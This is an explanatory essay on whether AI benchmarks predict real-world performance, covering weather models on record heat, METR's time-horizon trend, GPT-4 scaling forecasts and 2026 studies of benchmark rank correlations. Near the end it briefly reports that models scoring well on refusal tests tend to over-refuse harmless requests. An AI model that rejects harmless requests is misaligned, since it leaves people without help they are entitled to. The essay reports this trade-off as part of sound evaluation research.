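CASP and weather tests resemble the work they represent more closely than most benchmarks do. Multiple-choice law questions, for example, differ from legal practice, where a lawyer rarely has four answers to choose from. Biologists use AlphaFold as the CASp contest does, giving it an amino acid sequence and getting a predicted structure. A weather service gives its model the current state of the atmosphere and gets a forecast of a later state, which is also how the model is tested on past weather.

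The test cases are also new to the system. CASP's answers are unpublished, and weather researchers test on years after those in the training data. CASP's organisers still have to check for leaks. In 2025 they learned that 5 of the 25 structures of a coronavirus protein in the 2024 round had become public before the deadline, and removed those five from the results.

Finally, these tests check predictions against what happens in nature. Nobody writes the questions, so the data cannot contain a question writer's habits, like the "not" and "never" that gave away answers in the language tests. Breast screening, where test results also correctly forecast performance, had a similar advantage because researchers could check who had developed cancer. Weather services also get a new outcome every day, so they can soon notice if a model gets worse.

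### Record-breaking weather

A score averaged over a year is a poor measure of performance on rare events, which are often the ones people most need to be warned about. Record heat is a distribution shift because the model still predicts temperature, but the values lie outside the local range in its training data.

Zhang and colleagues collected every case in 2020 in which temperature or wind broke the 1979–2017 record for that place and month. There were 162,751 cases of record heat, though one heatwave can account for thousands. The ranking reversed on these cases, with HRES making smaller errors than the AI models for heat, cold and wind at almost every forecast length. The AI models predicted too few records, and their errors grew with the margin by which the weather broke the record. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the models have a structural problem with unfamiliar conditions,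 and expected AI ensembles to have similar difficulties.

Two groups challenged this in October 2026: Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, and Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, in *Beyond the record*. Both groups point out that training models like GraphCast to minimise squared error makes them predict the average of the possible outcomes. Suppose the record is 40°C, and 36°C and 42°C are equally likely. The best single forecast by squared error is 39°C, which is below the record and 3°C too low whenever the record is broken. Underestimating records therefore doesn't prove that a model cannot handle unfamiliar weather.

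Averaging does not explain why HRES did better. A model that picked one of the two outcomes at random would be right on half of the record days and 6 degrees too low on the others. Its RMSE on those days would be √(36/2), or about 4.2 degrees, which is worse than the 3 degrees from averaging.

The choice of reference data seems to matter more for temperature records than for wind records. Zhang and colleagues had mostly scored AI models against ERA5, but scored HRES against ECMWF's own estimate of the weather at the start of each forecast. Van Velthoven and colleagues repeated the comparison with the same reference for every model. For forecasts two days ahead, the AI models had smaller errors than HRES on heat and cold records when ERA5 was the reference, but larger errors when ECMWF's estimate was the reference. On wind records, HRES had smaller errors with either reference.

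The two references often differ on whether a record occurred. Wessel and colleagues found 622,799 cases of record heat for 2022 in ERA5 and 795,818 in ECMWF's estimate, but only 317,268 cases appeared in both.

### Ensembles and the chance of a record

Both groups argue that a fairer test would use ensembles, which can give the probability that a record will be broken. One measure of such forecasts is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, counting the outcome as 1 if the record is broken and 0 if it isn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 30% scores 0.49 if the record is broken and 0.09 if it isn't. The score penalises false alarms as well as missed records.

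Wessel and colleagues compared forecasts of heat in 2022 from ECMWF's physical ensemble and two AI ensembles. Three days ahead, the Brier score for record heat was 24% better for Google's WeatherNext 2 than for the physical ensemble. Depending on the forecast length, 39% to 45% of records were hotter than every forecast in the physical ensemble, compared with 9% to 17% for WeatherNext 2. For London on 19 July 2022, even the physical forecasts made 12 hours ahead were all too cool.

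Weather services usually correct such errors statistically before they issue a forecast. A standard correction cut the share of records the physical ensemble missed to between 9% and 16%, about the same as WeatherNext 2's, but the physical ensemble's Brier score was still worse. The AI ensembles were also ahead, though by less, when Wessel and colleagues used measurements from 5,778 weather stations. WeatherNext 2's advantage there was 10% for forecasts three days ahead and 19% for forecasts three and a half days ahead.

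Van Velthoven and colleagues found that the four AI ensembles they tested generally beat the physical ensemble on record heat and cold when ERA5 was the reference. Zhang's expectation about AI ensembles was therefore too pessimistic for temperature. The results for wind were mixed, and one small AI model was clearly worse than the physical ensemble.

A better score did not always mean better warnings. In forecasts made two days ahead, about 99% of WeatherNext 2's improvement on record heat came from cases in which no record occurred. It gave lower probabilities to records that never happened, but its forecasts were hardly better when a record was broken. Only 28 cases exceeded the old record by a very large margin, too few to show how well the models would forecast the most extreme heatwaves.

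Both groups studied a single year, and neither tested rainfall or tropical cyclones. A coastal town deciding whether to evacuate needs to know both a cyclone's path and its strength. A presentation by Zhang and colleagues cites studies in which AI models predicted the path more accurately than HRES, but physical models predicted the strength better.

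## Forecasts from trends in benchmark scores

Trend forecasts have a mixed record. Before OpenAI finished training GPT-4, it accurately predicted some of the model's results from smaller models. In 2021, forecasters expected AI to need almost four years to solve half the problems in a mathematics benchmark, but it needed less than one. METR, which ran the trial of AI tools with experienced programmers, also tracks the length of the software tasks AI can complete. By late 2026 that length had grown faster than METR's original trend implied, but agents did much worse on the work that AI companies' own staff do.

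### Fitting a curve

A forecaster plots past scores against their dates, or against the computing power used to train each model. The forecaster then chooses a type of curve, fits it to the points, and extends it to predict further scores. Several types of curve may fit the same points but give different forecasts.

A straight line eventually predicts a score above 100%, so people often use an S-shaped curve, which starts slowly, climbs and levels off:

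score = *L* / (1 + e^(−*k*(*t* − *m*))).

Here *L* is the ceiling, *k* sets how fast the score rises, *t* is the year and *m* is the year in which the score reaches half its ceiling. Suppose the best scores in four successive years are 2%, 4%, 8% and 14%. A curve with a ceiling of 100% (*k* = 0.69, *m* = 6.6) fits them, but so does one with a ceiling of 40% (*k* = 0.77, *m* = 4.9):

| Year | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
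|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling of 100% | 2 | 4 | 8 | 14 | 25 | 40 | 57 | 72 |
| Ceiling of 40% | 2 | 4 | 8 | 13 | 21 | 28 | 33 | 37 |

The curves are one point apart in year 4 and 35 points apart in year 8. On a benchmark with 100 items, chance can move a score of 14% by about seven points either way, so the first four scores cannot show which curve is right. Both curves grow almost exponentially at first, and the ceiling has little effect until growth slows. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives this as a reason for not fitting an S-shaped curve to its data, in which growth has not yet slowed.

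### Predicting GPT-4 from smaller models

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes two forecasts based on computing power. The first was for the model's loss, its error in predicting text. OpenAI trained small models in the same way as GPT-4, with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power, and fitted

loss = *aCᵇ* + *c*,

where *C* is the computing power. The exponent *b* is negative, so the first term shrinks as *C* grows, while *c* is the loss that would remain however large the model became. OpenAI made the forecast shortly after training began, and GPT-4's final loss was very close to it.

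Loss does not tell a user what a model can do, so OpenAI also forecast results on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. It used models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's computing power and fitted

−(average of log pass rate) = *αC*^(−*k*),

where the pass rate is the share of attempts that solve a problem. Suppose the left-hand side halves with every tenfold increase in computing power. Over a thousandfold increase it might fall from 4.0 to 0.5, which corresponds to a rise in the typical pass rate from about 2% (e⁻⁴) to 61% (e⁻⁰·⁵). A forecaster who looked only at the small models' pass rates might not have expected such a jump.

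OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems because small models solve them too rarely for anyone to estimate a pass rate. It sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty and recorded its forecasts before GPT-4's training ended. The forecast for the third-easiest group was very accurate. The forecasts for the other groups were almost as accurate, except that GPT-4 did worse than forecast on the easiest problems.

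These forecasts were easier to make because the developer, training method and test all stayed the same. OpenAI acknowledged that other abilities remained hard to predict. One example was performance on Hindsight Neglect, a task in which the model must judge whether a bet was worth taking regardless of how it turned out. Larger models had done worse on it than smaller ones, but GPT-4 reversed the trend, so extrapolating from the earlier results would have wrongly predicted a further decline.

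### Averages, single tasks and agents

*How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (David Owen, 2024) related benchmark scores to computing power and found that an average over many tasks is easier to forecast than a score on one of them. Errors in opposite directions partly cancel in the average. If forecasts for ten tasks are each typically wrong by 10 points, and the errors are independent, the forecast for their average will typically be wrong by about 3 points. The more accurate average doesn't help someone who needs a model for one particular task.

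*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) traces an added difficulty in forecasting multiple-choice scores to the probability that a model assigns to the wrong options. Suppose a small model gives the right option a probability of 30% and the three wrong ones 25%, 25% and 20%. It picks the right option and scores 1. A larger model gives the right option 40% but one of the wrong ones 45%, so it scores 0 even though it gives the right option a higher probability than the small model did. Forecasting the score therefore also requires forecasting how the model will divide the remaining probability among the wrong options.

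*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan et al., 2024) forecasts scores on one kind of test from scores on another. Ruan and co-authors used results from about 100 public models and trained none of their own. A single curve relating computing power to ability is hard to fit to all models, because some developers get more ability from the same computing power. Ruan and co-authors assumed that a few underlying abilities account for most scores, and that developers differ only in how efficiently they turn computing power into those abilities. Scores on harder tasks then followed smooth S-shaped curves as the underlying abilities rose. Using simpler benchmarks, they could closely predict GPT-4's performance as an agent.

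This result is encouraging because agent tasks differ in type from ordinary benchmark questions. But GPT-4 had been available for a year by then, so this was a check against known results rather than a forecast. The agent scores also came from benchmarks, so they provide little evidence of how GPT-4 would do as an agent in someone's job.

### The 2021 forecasting contest

In 2021 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts, through the prediction platform Hypermind, of the best AI scores on four benchmarks each June from 2022 to 2025. One of the benchmarks was MATH, a set of contest problems that require a written answer and are not multiple choice. The best score at the time was 6.9%. MATH's creators had found that accuracy rose very slowly with model size, and they expected substantial progress to need better algorithms as well as larger models.

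The forecasters predicted 21% for 2023, 31% for 2024 and 52% for 2025. Steinhardt found even this pace surprisingly fast, but the best score was already 50.3% in June 2022. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, were also far above the forecasters' range that year.

After a year of results, forecasters still underestimated progress on MMLU. In mid-2022 their median forecast for June 2023 was 72.5%. Steinhardt called this too low, because just combining the strengths of two existing models would give about 74%. GPT-4 then scored 86.4%. The forecasters did better on MATH in that second year, when the result fell within their range.

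The early MATH scores came from models that answered without writing out their working. Later systems wrote out each step, tried a problem many times and chose the most common answer. A curve fitted to the early scores could not have included the effect of these methods, because nobody had yet tried them on the benchmark. Hypermind's software also limited how wide a range forecasters could enter, which may explain part of the forecast error on MMLU but little of the error on MATH.

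### METR's time horizon

A single benchmark is of little use for long-run trends because the best models soon reach its maximum score. In March 2025, METR proposed a measure without a maximum, the 50% time horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) defines this as the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model completes with a 50% success rate.

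METR used 170 tasks, nearly all in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest tasks take a person a few seconds. One of these is to pick out which of four files is a shell script (a list of commands for the computer). A nine-minute task is to fix the input files of a molecular simulation, and an eight-hour one is to make a program for testing trading strategies run much faster. METR paid skilled professionals to do most of the tasks and averaged the times of those who succeeded. Each model then tried each task about eight times.

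For each model, Kwa and colleagues fitted

*p* = σ(*β*(log *h* − log *t*)),

where *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the human time for the task, *h* is the model's horizon and *β* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The function σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)) turns any number into a probability. When *t* equals *h*, the bracket is zero and *p* is 50%.

OpenAI's o3 had a 50% horizon of 110 minutes. With natural logarithms and a *β* of 0.86, it would succeed on 80% of tasks that take a person 22 minutes and on 22% of those that take eight hours. Its 80% horizon would therefore be a fifth of its 50% horizon, which matches Kwa and colleagues' finding that models' 80% horizons are four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons.

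METR looked at GPT-5's results on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, close to its horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. The model always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. A horizon of two hours therefore does not mean that a model has an even chance on every two-hour task.

Horizons had doubled every 207 days since 2019 (margin of error 166 to 240 days), rising from 2 seconds for GPT-2 to 110 minutes for o3. Kwa and colleagues extended this trend to tasks that take a month of work (167 hours). Their central estimate was that AI would reach this length in mid-2029. They noted that progress since 2024 seemed faster, in which case AI might reach it around 2027.

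### From early 2025 to late 2026

Extending the same line to September 2026, when GPT-6 Astra came out, gives a time horizon of about 10 hours. That date is about 510 days after o3's release, or 2.46 doublings of 207 days, and the calculation is 110 minutes × 2^2.46. The table shows the results for other doubling times and a later starting point, with figures from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which re-estimated horizons on 228 tasks.

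| Starting point | Models used for the trend | Doubling time | Horizon implied for September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3, April 2025 (110 minutes) | Since 2019 | 207 days | 10 hours |
| o3, April 2025 (110 minutes) | From 2024 | 143 days | 22 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 (320 minutes) | Since 2023 | 131 days | 25 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 (320 minutes) | Since 2024 | 89 days | about 50 hours |

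Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published new METR measurements on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. If a working week is 40 hours, the long-run trend from early 2025 was too low by a factor of four. Of the two forecasts from late 2025, one was too low and the other too high. Faisal gives the latest doubling time as 3.6 months, or about 110 days.

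### How uncertain the long horizons are

Few people have been timed on tasks as long as the ones the newest models can do. METR's January 2026 set had 31 tasks estimated to take eight hours or more, but METR had human times for only five of them. Claude Opus 4.5's estimated time horizon was 320 minutes, with an error range of 170 to 729 minutes. By May, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours with that set were unreliable. The November update added much longer tasks, but their lengths are also estimates.

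The growth rate is more certain than the horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a re-analysis by a pseudonymous blogger, allowed for errors in the human times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But if METR's testers were systematically faster or slower than typical professionals, by as much as individuals usually differ, every horizon would change by a factor of 2.3. A 40-hour horizon could then be from 17 to 92 hours. This kind of error changes the horizons of old and new models by the same factor, so the doubling time stays the same. The doubling time would change only if the testers' skill varied with the length of the task, for example because METR gave its hardest tasks to its best people. ErnestScribbler could not check this without more data from METR.

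The choice of tasks also affects the trend. When METR changed its set of tasks in January, the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days, because GPT-4's estimated horizon went down and GPT-5's went up. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) found that the time a task takes people is an uneven guide to how hard it is for AI. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks are hardly more difficult for models than shorter ones. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The horizons of leading models moved through this easier range in the years from GPT-4 to o3, which may have made progress in those years look faster than it was. This can't explain the rapid doubling since then, because the horizons were already past 30 minutes.

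The post *How to game the METR plot* argues that the original set had only 14 tasks in the range that separated the leading models, so solving one or two more could raise a model's horizon considerably. Most of these tasks were cybersecurity puzzles and machine-learning jobs, which developers train for anyway. The larger set makes horizons less sensitive to a few results, but the overlap with what developers train for remains, and it is a reason to expect slower progress on work they do not train for.

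### Cleaner tasks than real work

METR's tasks come with complete instructions, and software can check most of the results, but real work often has neither. Kwa and colleagues tested whether this matters by rating their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether the situation changes while the agent works. Among tasks of the same length, models did worse on the messier ones, but they improved at a similar rate on messy and clean tasks. On this evidence, a forecast for messy work would start from a lower level but could use the same doubling time.

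That test covered only tasks with automatic scoring, but the November update included some that need judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the tests useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the method to other kinds of task, including self-driving and the use of ordinary computer programs, and found similar exponential growth but very different time horizons. METR expects horizons to range over several orders of magnitude across all paid work. A horizon measured on software tasks therefore cannot be used to forecast how long the horizon is in another field, such as bookkeeping.

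Even in software, the horizon depends on whose working time is used to measure the length of a task. The people METR timed were new to each task. On a small set of issues from METR's own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers, and AI did about as well as the contractors' times would predict. By that ratio, a task that takes a newcomer 40 hours might take a maintainer two to eight hours. This is consistent with METR's early 2025 trial, in which AI slowed down programmers who knew their projects well.

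OpenAI's figures for its own research staff are in the lower part of that range. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports how its agents perform inside the company. According to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026), they completed 46% of research tasks of two to four hours without help. The agents succeeded on 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the process of running a finished model.

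In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) uses these data and similar data from Google to argue that METR's trend greatly overstates what AI can do at work. Naam compares the task lengths at which agents succeed 80% of the time. An extrapolation for the best models on 1 September 2026 gives 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure, so that figure is about 12 minutes.

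Part of this gap comes from the extrapolation, which Naam bases on scores from Epoch AI's index instead of METR's measurements. By METR's usual ratio, a 50% horizon of 40 hours implies an 80% horizon of about eight hours, which is still about 40 times OpenAI's figure. Another part may come from tasks that were impossible as given, an objection Naam discusses. If a tenth of all requests are impossible, an agent needs to succeed on almost nine in ten of the others to reach 80% success on tasks of any length.

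Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted. This is evidence against using METR's doubling time for messy work, but it covers one company over about four months.

A time horizon does not show how much time a model will save. METR (2026) points out that estimating this would also require data on how long people spend instructing the model, waiting for it and checking its answers.

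### Forecasts that were too low or too high

Forecasts for single benchmarks have improved since Steinhardt's contest, though they still tend to be low. Epoch AI compared the median forecasts in a survey about 2025 with the results:

| Benchmark | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity problems) | 62% | 82% |

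These forecasters looked only about a year ahead, as did Bommarito and Katz when they correctly predicted that a model would pass the multiple-choice part of the bar exam. The distant future is much harder to judge, as shown by Epoch's remark that AI might not solve some of FrontierMath's hardest problems for decades.

Some forecasts were too high. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025 by the AI Futures Project, assumed that the growth rate of time horizons would increase. In a forum comment from August 2025, tdko noted that the scenario required a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of that month, when the best score was about 75%. Faulty problems in the benchmark helped keep scores below 85% for at least another six months. The scenario's curve also reached an 80% horizon of four hours by the end of 2025. Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 320 minutes, which implies an 80%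 horizon of about an hour at METR's usual ratio between the two.

Most of the low forecasts extended the slow progress made before developers found better methods. *AI 2027* forecast too much progress because it assumed an acceleration that had not yet appeared in the data and did not account for a benchmark's ceiling. By Naam's figures, the largest overestimates come from applying a trend in test results to work inside companies, where performance starts at a much lower level.

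It is too early to judge METR's forecast for month-long tasks. A model at 40 hours needs about two more doublings to reach 167 hours. That would happen in spring 2027 at the latest rate, or in late 2027 at the original rate of one doubling every 207 days. Both dates are well before the central estimate of mid-2029. METR will find it hard to confirm either date, because timing people on such tasks means paying each of them for a month's work.

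## Tests of prediction across many benchmarks and models

Three studies from 2026 tested prediction across dozens of models, which gives a broader picture than individual cases. Models that did well on one test of ability often did well on others, but the relationship was sometimes too weak to identify the best model for a particular task. Safety tests on the same subject often produced quite different rankings of the models. All three studies used scores on other tests as the outcome, rather than results in a clinic or a court.

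### Rank correlation

Researchers usually check ranking forecasts with a rank correlation. Suppose five models take a benchmark and then do a new task:

| Model | Rank on benchmark | Rank on new task | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| D | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| E | 5 | 4 | 1 |

The most common version, Spearman's ρ, is

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences) / (*n*(*n*² − 1)),

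where *n* is the number of models. The squared differences add up to 8, so ρ = 1 − 48/120 = 0.6. Identical orders give 1 and opposite orders give −1.

Another version, Kendall's τ, compares the order of each pair of models. Seven of the ten pairs here are in the same order on both lists and three are reversed, so τ = (7 − 3)/10 = 0.4. The two versions give different values for the same data, so a τ from one study is not comparable with a ρ from another.

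Five models are too few for a reliable result, since about one in six random orders would match the benchmark at least this well. A rank correlation also gives mistakes at the bottom of the list the same weight as mistakes at the top, although a buyer mostly cares about the top.

### Prediction beyond general ability

A benchmark has predictive validity if its scores help forecast a result outside the benchmark. But a spelling test might predict pupils' geography marks only because able pupils tend to do well in both subjects. A teacher who already knew the pupils' average marks would learn nothing about their geography from the spelling test. Psychologists use the term incremental validity for what a test adds to such general information.

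To measure what a benchmark adds to general measures, such as a model's size and its scores on unrelated tests, researchers use those measures to predict both the benchmark score and the outcome. They then correlate the errors in the two predictions, which gives a partial correlation. If it is close to zero, the benchmark adds almost nothing. A benchmark that only reflects general ability can still help a buyer choose the right model, but it is poor evidence that the model has the particular ability the benchmark is named after.

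### Common sense and practical language tasks

Gevers and Daelemans (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, tested whether commonsense benchmarks have this kind of validity. They ran 23 models with downloadable weights, from six families released between 2022 and 2024, on four commonsense benchmarks, including HellaSwag, and on revised versions of all four. They also ran the models on three control tests, one each for grammar, science, and mathematics and logic.

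The outcomes were scores on eight language tasks that depend on unstated everyday knowledge. In one, False Beliefs, the model must work out a character's mistaken belief. In another, TRIP, it must keep track of physical changes through a series of actions. Others involve sarcasm, indirect requests and what a speaker implies.

WinoGrande, a benchmark about what an ambiguous word refers to, had a rank correlation of 0.88 with the False Beliefs task. Most of the other correlations were much weaker. Averaged over the eight tasks, each benchmark's correlation was between 0.25 and 0.38. A model's rank typically changed by about six places between a benchmark and a task. Unrelated rankings of 23 models would differ by 7.7 places on average, so by this measure the benchmarks were only a little better than chance. On average, at most about one of a benchmark's three best models was also among the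 three best on a task.

Models with better commonsense scores tended to do worse on the task about implied meaning, by one of the two measures Gevers and Daelemans used.

They then calculated partial correlations that adjusted for model size, model family and the control tests. None was statistically significant, but this is weak evidence against the benchmarks, because 23 models are few for an analysis with so many controls and some estimates remained large.

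A second test gave a more favourable result for two tasks. Gevers and Daelemans fitted a formula to five model families and predicted scores in the sixth, leaving out each family in turn. They measured the predictions with *R*², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions no better than guessing the average score, and negative for worse ones. When the formula used only model size and the control tests, *R*² was −0.28 for False Beliefs and 0.04 for TRIP. Adding commonsense scores raised it to 0.48 and 0.45. For sarcasm and for another task about speakers' emotions, *R*² stayed below zero whichever scores they added.

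Some of the tasks were too small to measure models precisely. The emotion task had 31 items, so a score of 50% has a margin of error of about 18 points, and no benchmark could predict such noisy scores well. But the False Beliefs and presupposition tasks were similar in size, with about 192 and 201 items, and commonsense scores still predicted presupposition scores (*R*² = 0.24) much less well than False Beliefs scores.

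Removing or rewording poor questions did not make the benchmarks better predictors. Three of the four revised versions ranked the models much as the originals did. The fourth, a reworded WinoGrande, had a correlation of only 0.35 with False Beliefs, compared with 0.88 for the original. A cleaner test may be useful for other reasons, but its makers still need to check whether it predicts better.

### Two answers about economic benchmarks

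Some newer benchmarks imitate paid work. In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) investigated whether they measure anything that general tests miss. The data came from the public leaderboard of Artificial Analysis, which tests all its models in the same harness. On 6 July 2026, the leaderboard had enough scores for 421 model configurations (models with particular reasoning settings), 96 of which had scores on all twelve benchmarks in the study.

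Four of the twelve were economic benchmarks. GDPval uses professional tasks and ranks models by comparing their answers in pairs. Terminal-Bench v2.1 consists of command-line tasks, and two versions of τ-Bench test agents that use software tools while dealing with a simulated customer. The other eight cover academic knowledge, scientific coding, long documents and following instructions. The rank correlation was positive for every pair of benchmarks and averaged 0.79.

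Zhu first ran a structural test, using factor analysis. This method looks for a few hidden factors that could explain why scores rise and fall together. To decide how many factors to keep, Zhu compared each one's strength with what random data of the same size would produce:

| | Strength in the real scores | Threshold from random data |
|---|---|---|
| First factor | 9.53 | 1.79 |
| Second factor | 0.91 | 1.57 |

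Only the first factor passed. After Zhu adjusted the scores for release date, still only one factor passed, so the economic benchmarks did not form a separate factor.

In a second test, Zhu left out one economic benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other eleven. Using the average of those eleven gave an *R*² of 0.77. Describing each model by three factors instead gave 0.81, and the improvement was statistically significant for three of the four economic benchmarks. This suggests that the scores reflect more than one ability.

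The tests can disagree because they have different thresholds. A second factor must stand out from noise across all twelve benchmarks, but a prediction can improve slightly but consistently without one. Zhu concludes that anyone who says a benchmark is valid should state which test it passed.

However, the predictive result depends on the statistical method, which was ridge regression, a linear method. With two methods based on decision trees, the average predicted all four economic benchmarks better than the three factors did. Zhu had fixed the hypotheses before collecting the data but had not chosen a method for this test in advance. The tree methods made larger errors overall, which is a good reason to favour the linear result, but that result is less certain than its margin of error suggests.

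Using three factors also improved the predictions for the eight other benchmarks, by slightly more on average, so the result does not show that economic benchmarks are special. Zhu also included the other three economic benchmarks among the eleven predictors of GDPval. Leaving out all four economic benchmarks together would have better tested whether academic scores can predict them.

For a buyer, the difference between 0.77 and 0.81 is small, and a general index would forecast most of the variation in economic scores. Individual models could still score far from the forecast. On GDPval, Grok 4.3 in a non-reasoning setting scored more than one standard deviation above what the factors predicted, and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored below its prediction.

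Much of the agreement between benchmarks may also come from comparing old models with new ones. Release date alone accounted for about half of the variation in the first factor. If newer models are better at nearly everything, any two benchmarks will rank a 2024 model below a 2026 model. Buyers usually choose among models released within a few months of each other, and a correlation of 0.79 may overstate how well benchmarks agree on those models. ImageNet scores had the same weakness on practical images.

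### Shared subject or shared format

*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* compared benchmarks by subject. The researchers ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 17 testing abilities such as reasoning and 39 testing aspects of safety such as bias. They dropped four benchmarks because of saturation and four because the rankings depended too much on whether models followed instructions for formatting answers.

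A reasoning test and a knowledge test ranked models about as similarly as two tests of the same kind did. If the benchmarks' labels were accurate, rankings should have been more similar within each kind. The labels therefore add little to a forecast of how models will rank on either kind of test.

Safety tests of bias, of refusing harmful requests and of detecting unsafe content often had correlations near or below zero with other tests on the same subject. The tests may still be sound, because a word like "bias" covers many different things. But a company cannot assume that a model with a good score on one bias test will do well on another.

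Models' accuracy rankings on BBQ, a widely used bias benchmark, were closer to their rankings on reasoning tests than to their rankings on other bias tests. In a typical BBQ question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to say which of them is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model might choose John because of a stereotype or because it reasons badly. According to *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that companies publish with a new commercial model.

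The researchers also compared three formats across tests of reasoning, reading comprehension and refusal: multiple-choice questions, written answers that must match a key, and written answers that a language model grades. A shared format predicted agreement between tests about twice as strongly as a shared subject did. When the researchers compared only tests graded by a language model with all the others, subject no longer helped to predict agreement. For example, a multiple-choice test of refusal was more like other multiple-choice tests than like refusal tests with written answers.

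Nobody designed these benchmarks to pair every subject with every format, so the analysis cannot fully separate the effects of the two. Nor does it show that a shared format is enough for a good forecast. Gevers and Daelemans tested everything as multiple choice, and their benchmark scores still failed to predict performance on most of the tasks.

Models that scored well on refusing harmful requests tended to score badly on tests of over-refusal, which penalise models for rejecting harmless ones. The makers of these tests intended them to differ in this way. A company that chose a model by its refusal score alone could get one that rejects customers' harmless requests.

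### Hardt on rankings and scores

In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Hardt, 2026), Moritz Hardt, a director at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, argues that rankings are the main scientific result of benchmarks. According to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), he considers benchmarks broken but fixable and calls them "the mistake that made machine learning".

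Hardt writes in an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems that accuracy figures change from one dataset to another, even when the datasets are similar, but the models' ranking mostly stays the same. The ImageNet results on new web photographs fit this pattern. Researchers also built ImageNot, a dataset that matched ImageNet in size but used noisy web images as different from ImageNet's as possible. The best-known network designs, trained on ImageNot from scratch, ranked in the same order as on ImageNet.

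Hardt thinks rankings of language models are less stable, for three reasons:

- Some developers have trained their models on material much closer to the test than others have.
- Averages over many tasks can be fragile. Adding weak models to the comparison can change the order of the leaders if the average depends on how models rank against each other.
- People are running out of ways to grade models that are better than they are. Language models can act as judges, but they favour their own answers. Once a new model is as good as its judge, even the best statistical correction is worth no more than doubling the number of answers that people grade.

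Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2025), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, tested a remedy for the first problem. They compared 61 models on 24 benchmarks, first as released and then after fine-tuning every model on the same examples for each benchmark. The average τ between benchmarks rose from 0.51 to 0.74, which means that two benchmarks agreed on which of two models was better about 75% of the time before fine-tuning and about 87% after. The gain was especially large for MRPC, a GLUE task about whether two sentences mean the same thing, where the average τ rose from 0.23 to 0.73.

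This supports Hardt's explanation that unequal preparation disturbs the rankings. But most people use a model as its developer released it, so the lower figure applies to them. The higher figure matters more to a company that plans to fine-tune a model for its own work. Both figures may be too high for choosing between models of similar ability, because the models tested ranged from a small version of GPT-2, released in 2019, to much stronger models with 14 billion parameters.

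The three 2026 studies partly support Hardt's view of rankings. Zhu found strong agreement between benchmarks, though the spread of release dates probably increased it. Ability tests in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* also agreed fairly well, but many safety tests did not. Gevers and Daelemans found that commonsense rankings mostly did not carry over to practical language tasks. Unequal preparation may explain some of this, but they did not fine-tune their models, so their results cannot show how much. None of the three studies tests Hardt's claim that scores themselves do not carry over, because all of them compared models' relative positions.

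### Other benchmarks as outcomes

The tasks in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* are themselves small sets of multiple-choice questions. Ruan and co-authors used simpler tests to predict agent scores, which also came from benchmarks. Zhu acknowledges that the leaderboard data do not show whether any of the scores predict performance on real professional tasks. Zhu also describes how Wan and other researchers built benchmarks for particular occupations and compared them with general ones, using ten models. The occupational benchmarks usually predicted GDPval scores at least as well as the general ones did, but GDPval is also only an imitation of paid work.

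*Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 benchmarks, found that only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing models. Without these, readers cannot tell whether a small lead on a benchmark is due to chance, let alone whether it would hold on other tasks.

Testing predictions against real outcomes would be expensive because a rank correlation needs many models. The British trial of medical chatbots had about 325 people in each group. The same design with 23 models would need about 7,500 people using chatbots, plus a control group. Epoch AI did use its own staff's real tasks, but it compared only two nearly tied models, which are too few to test a ranking.
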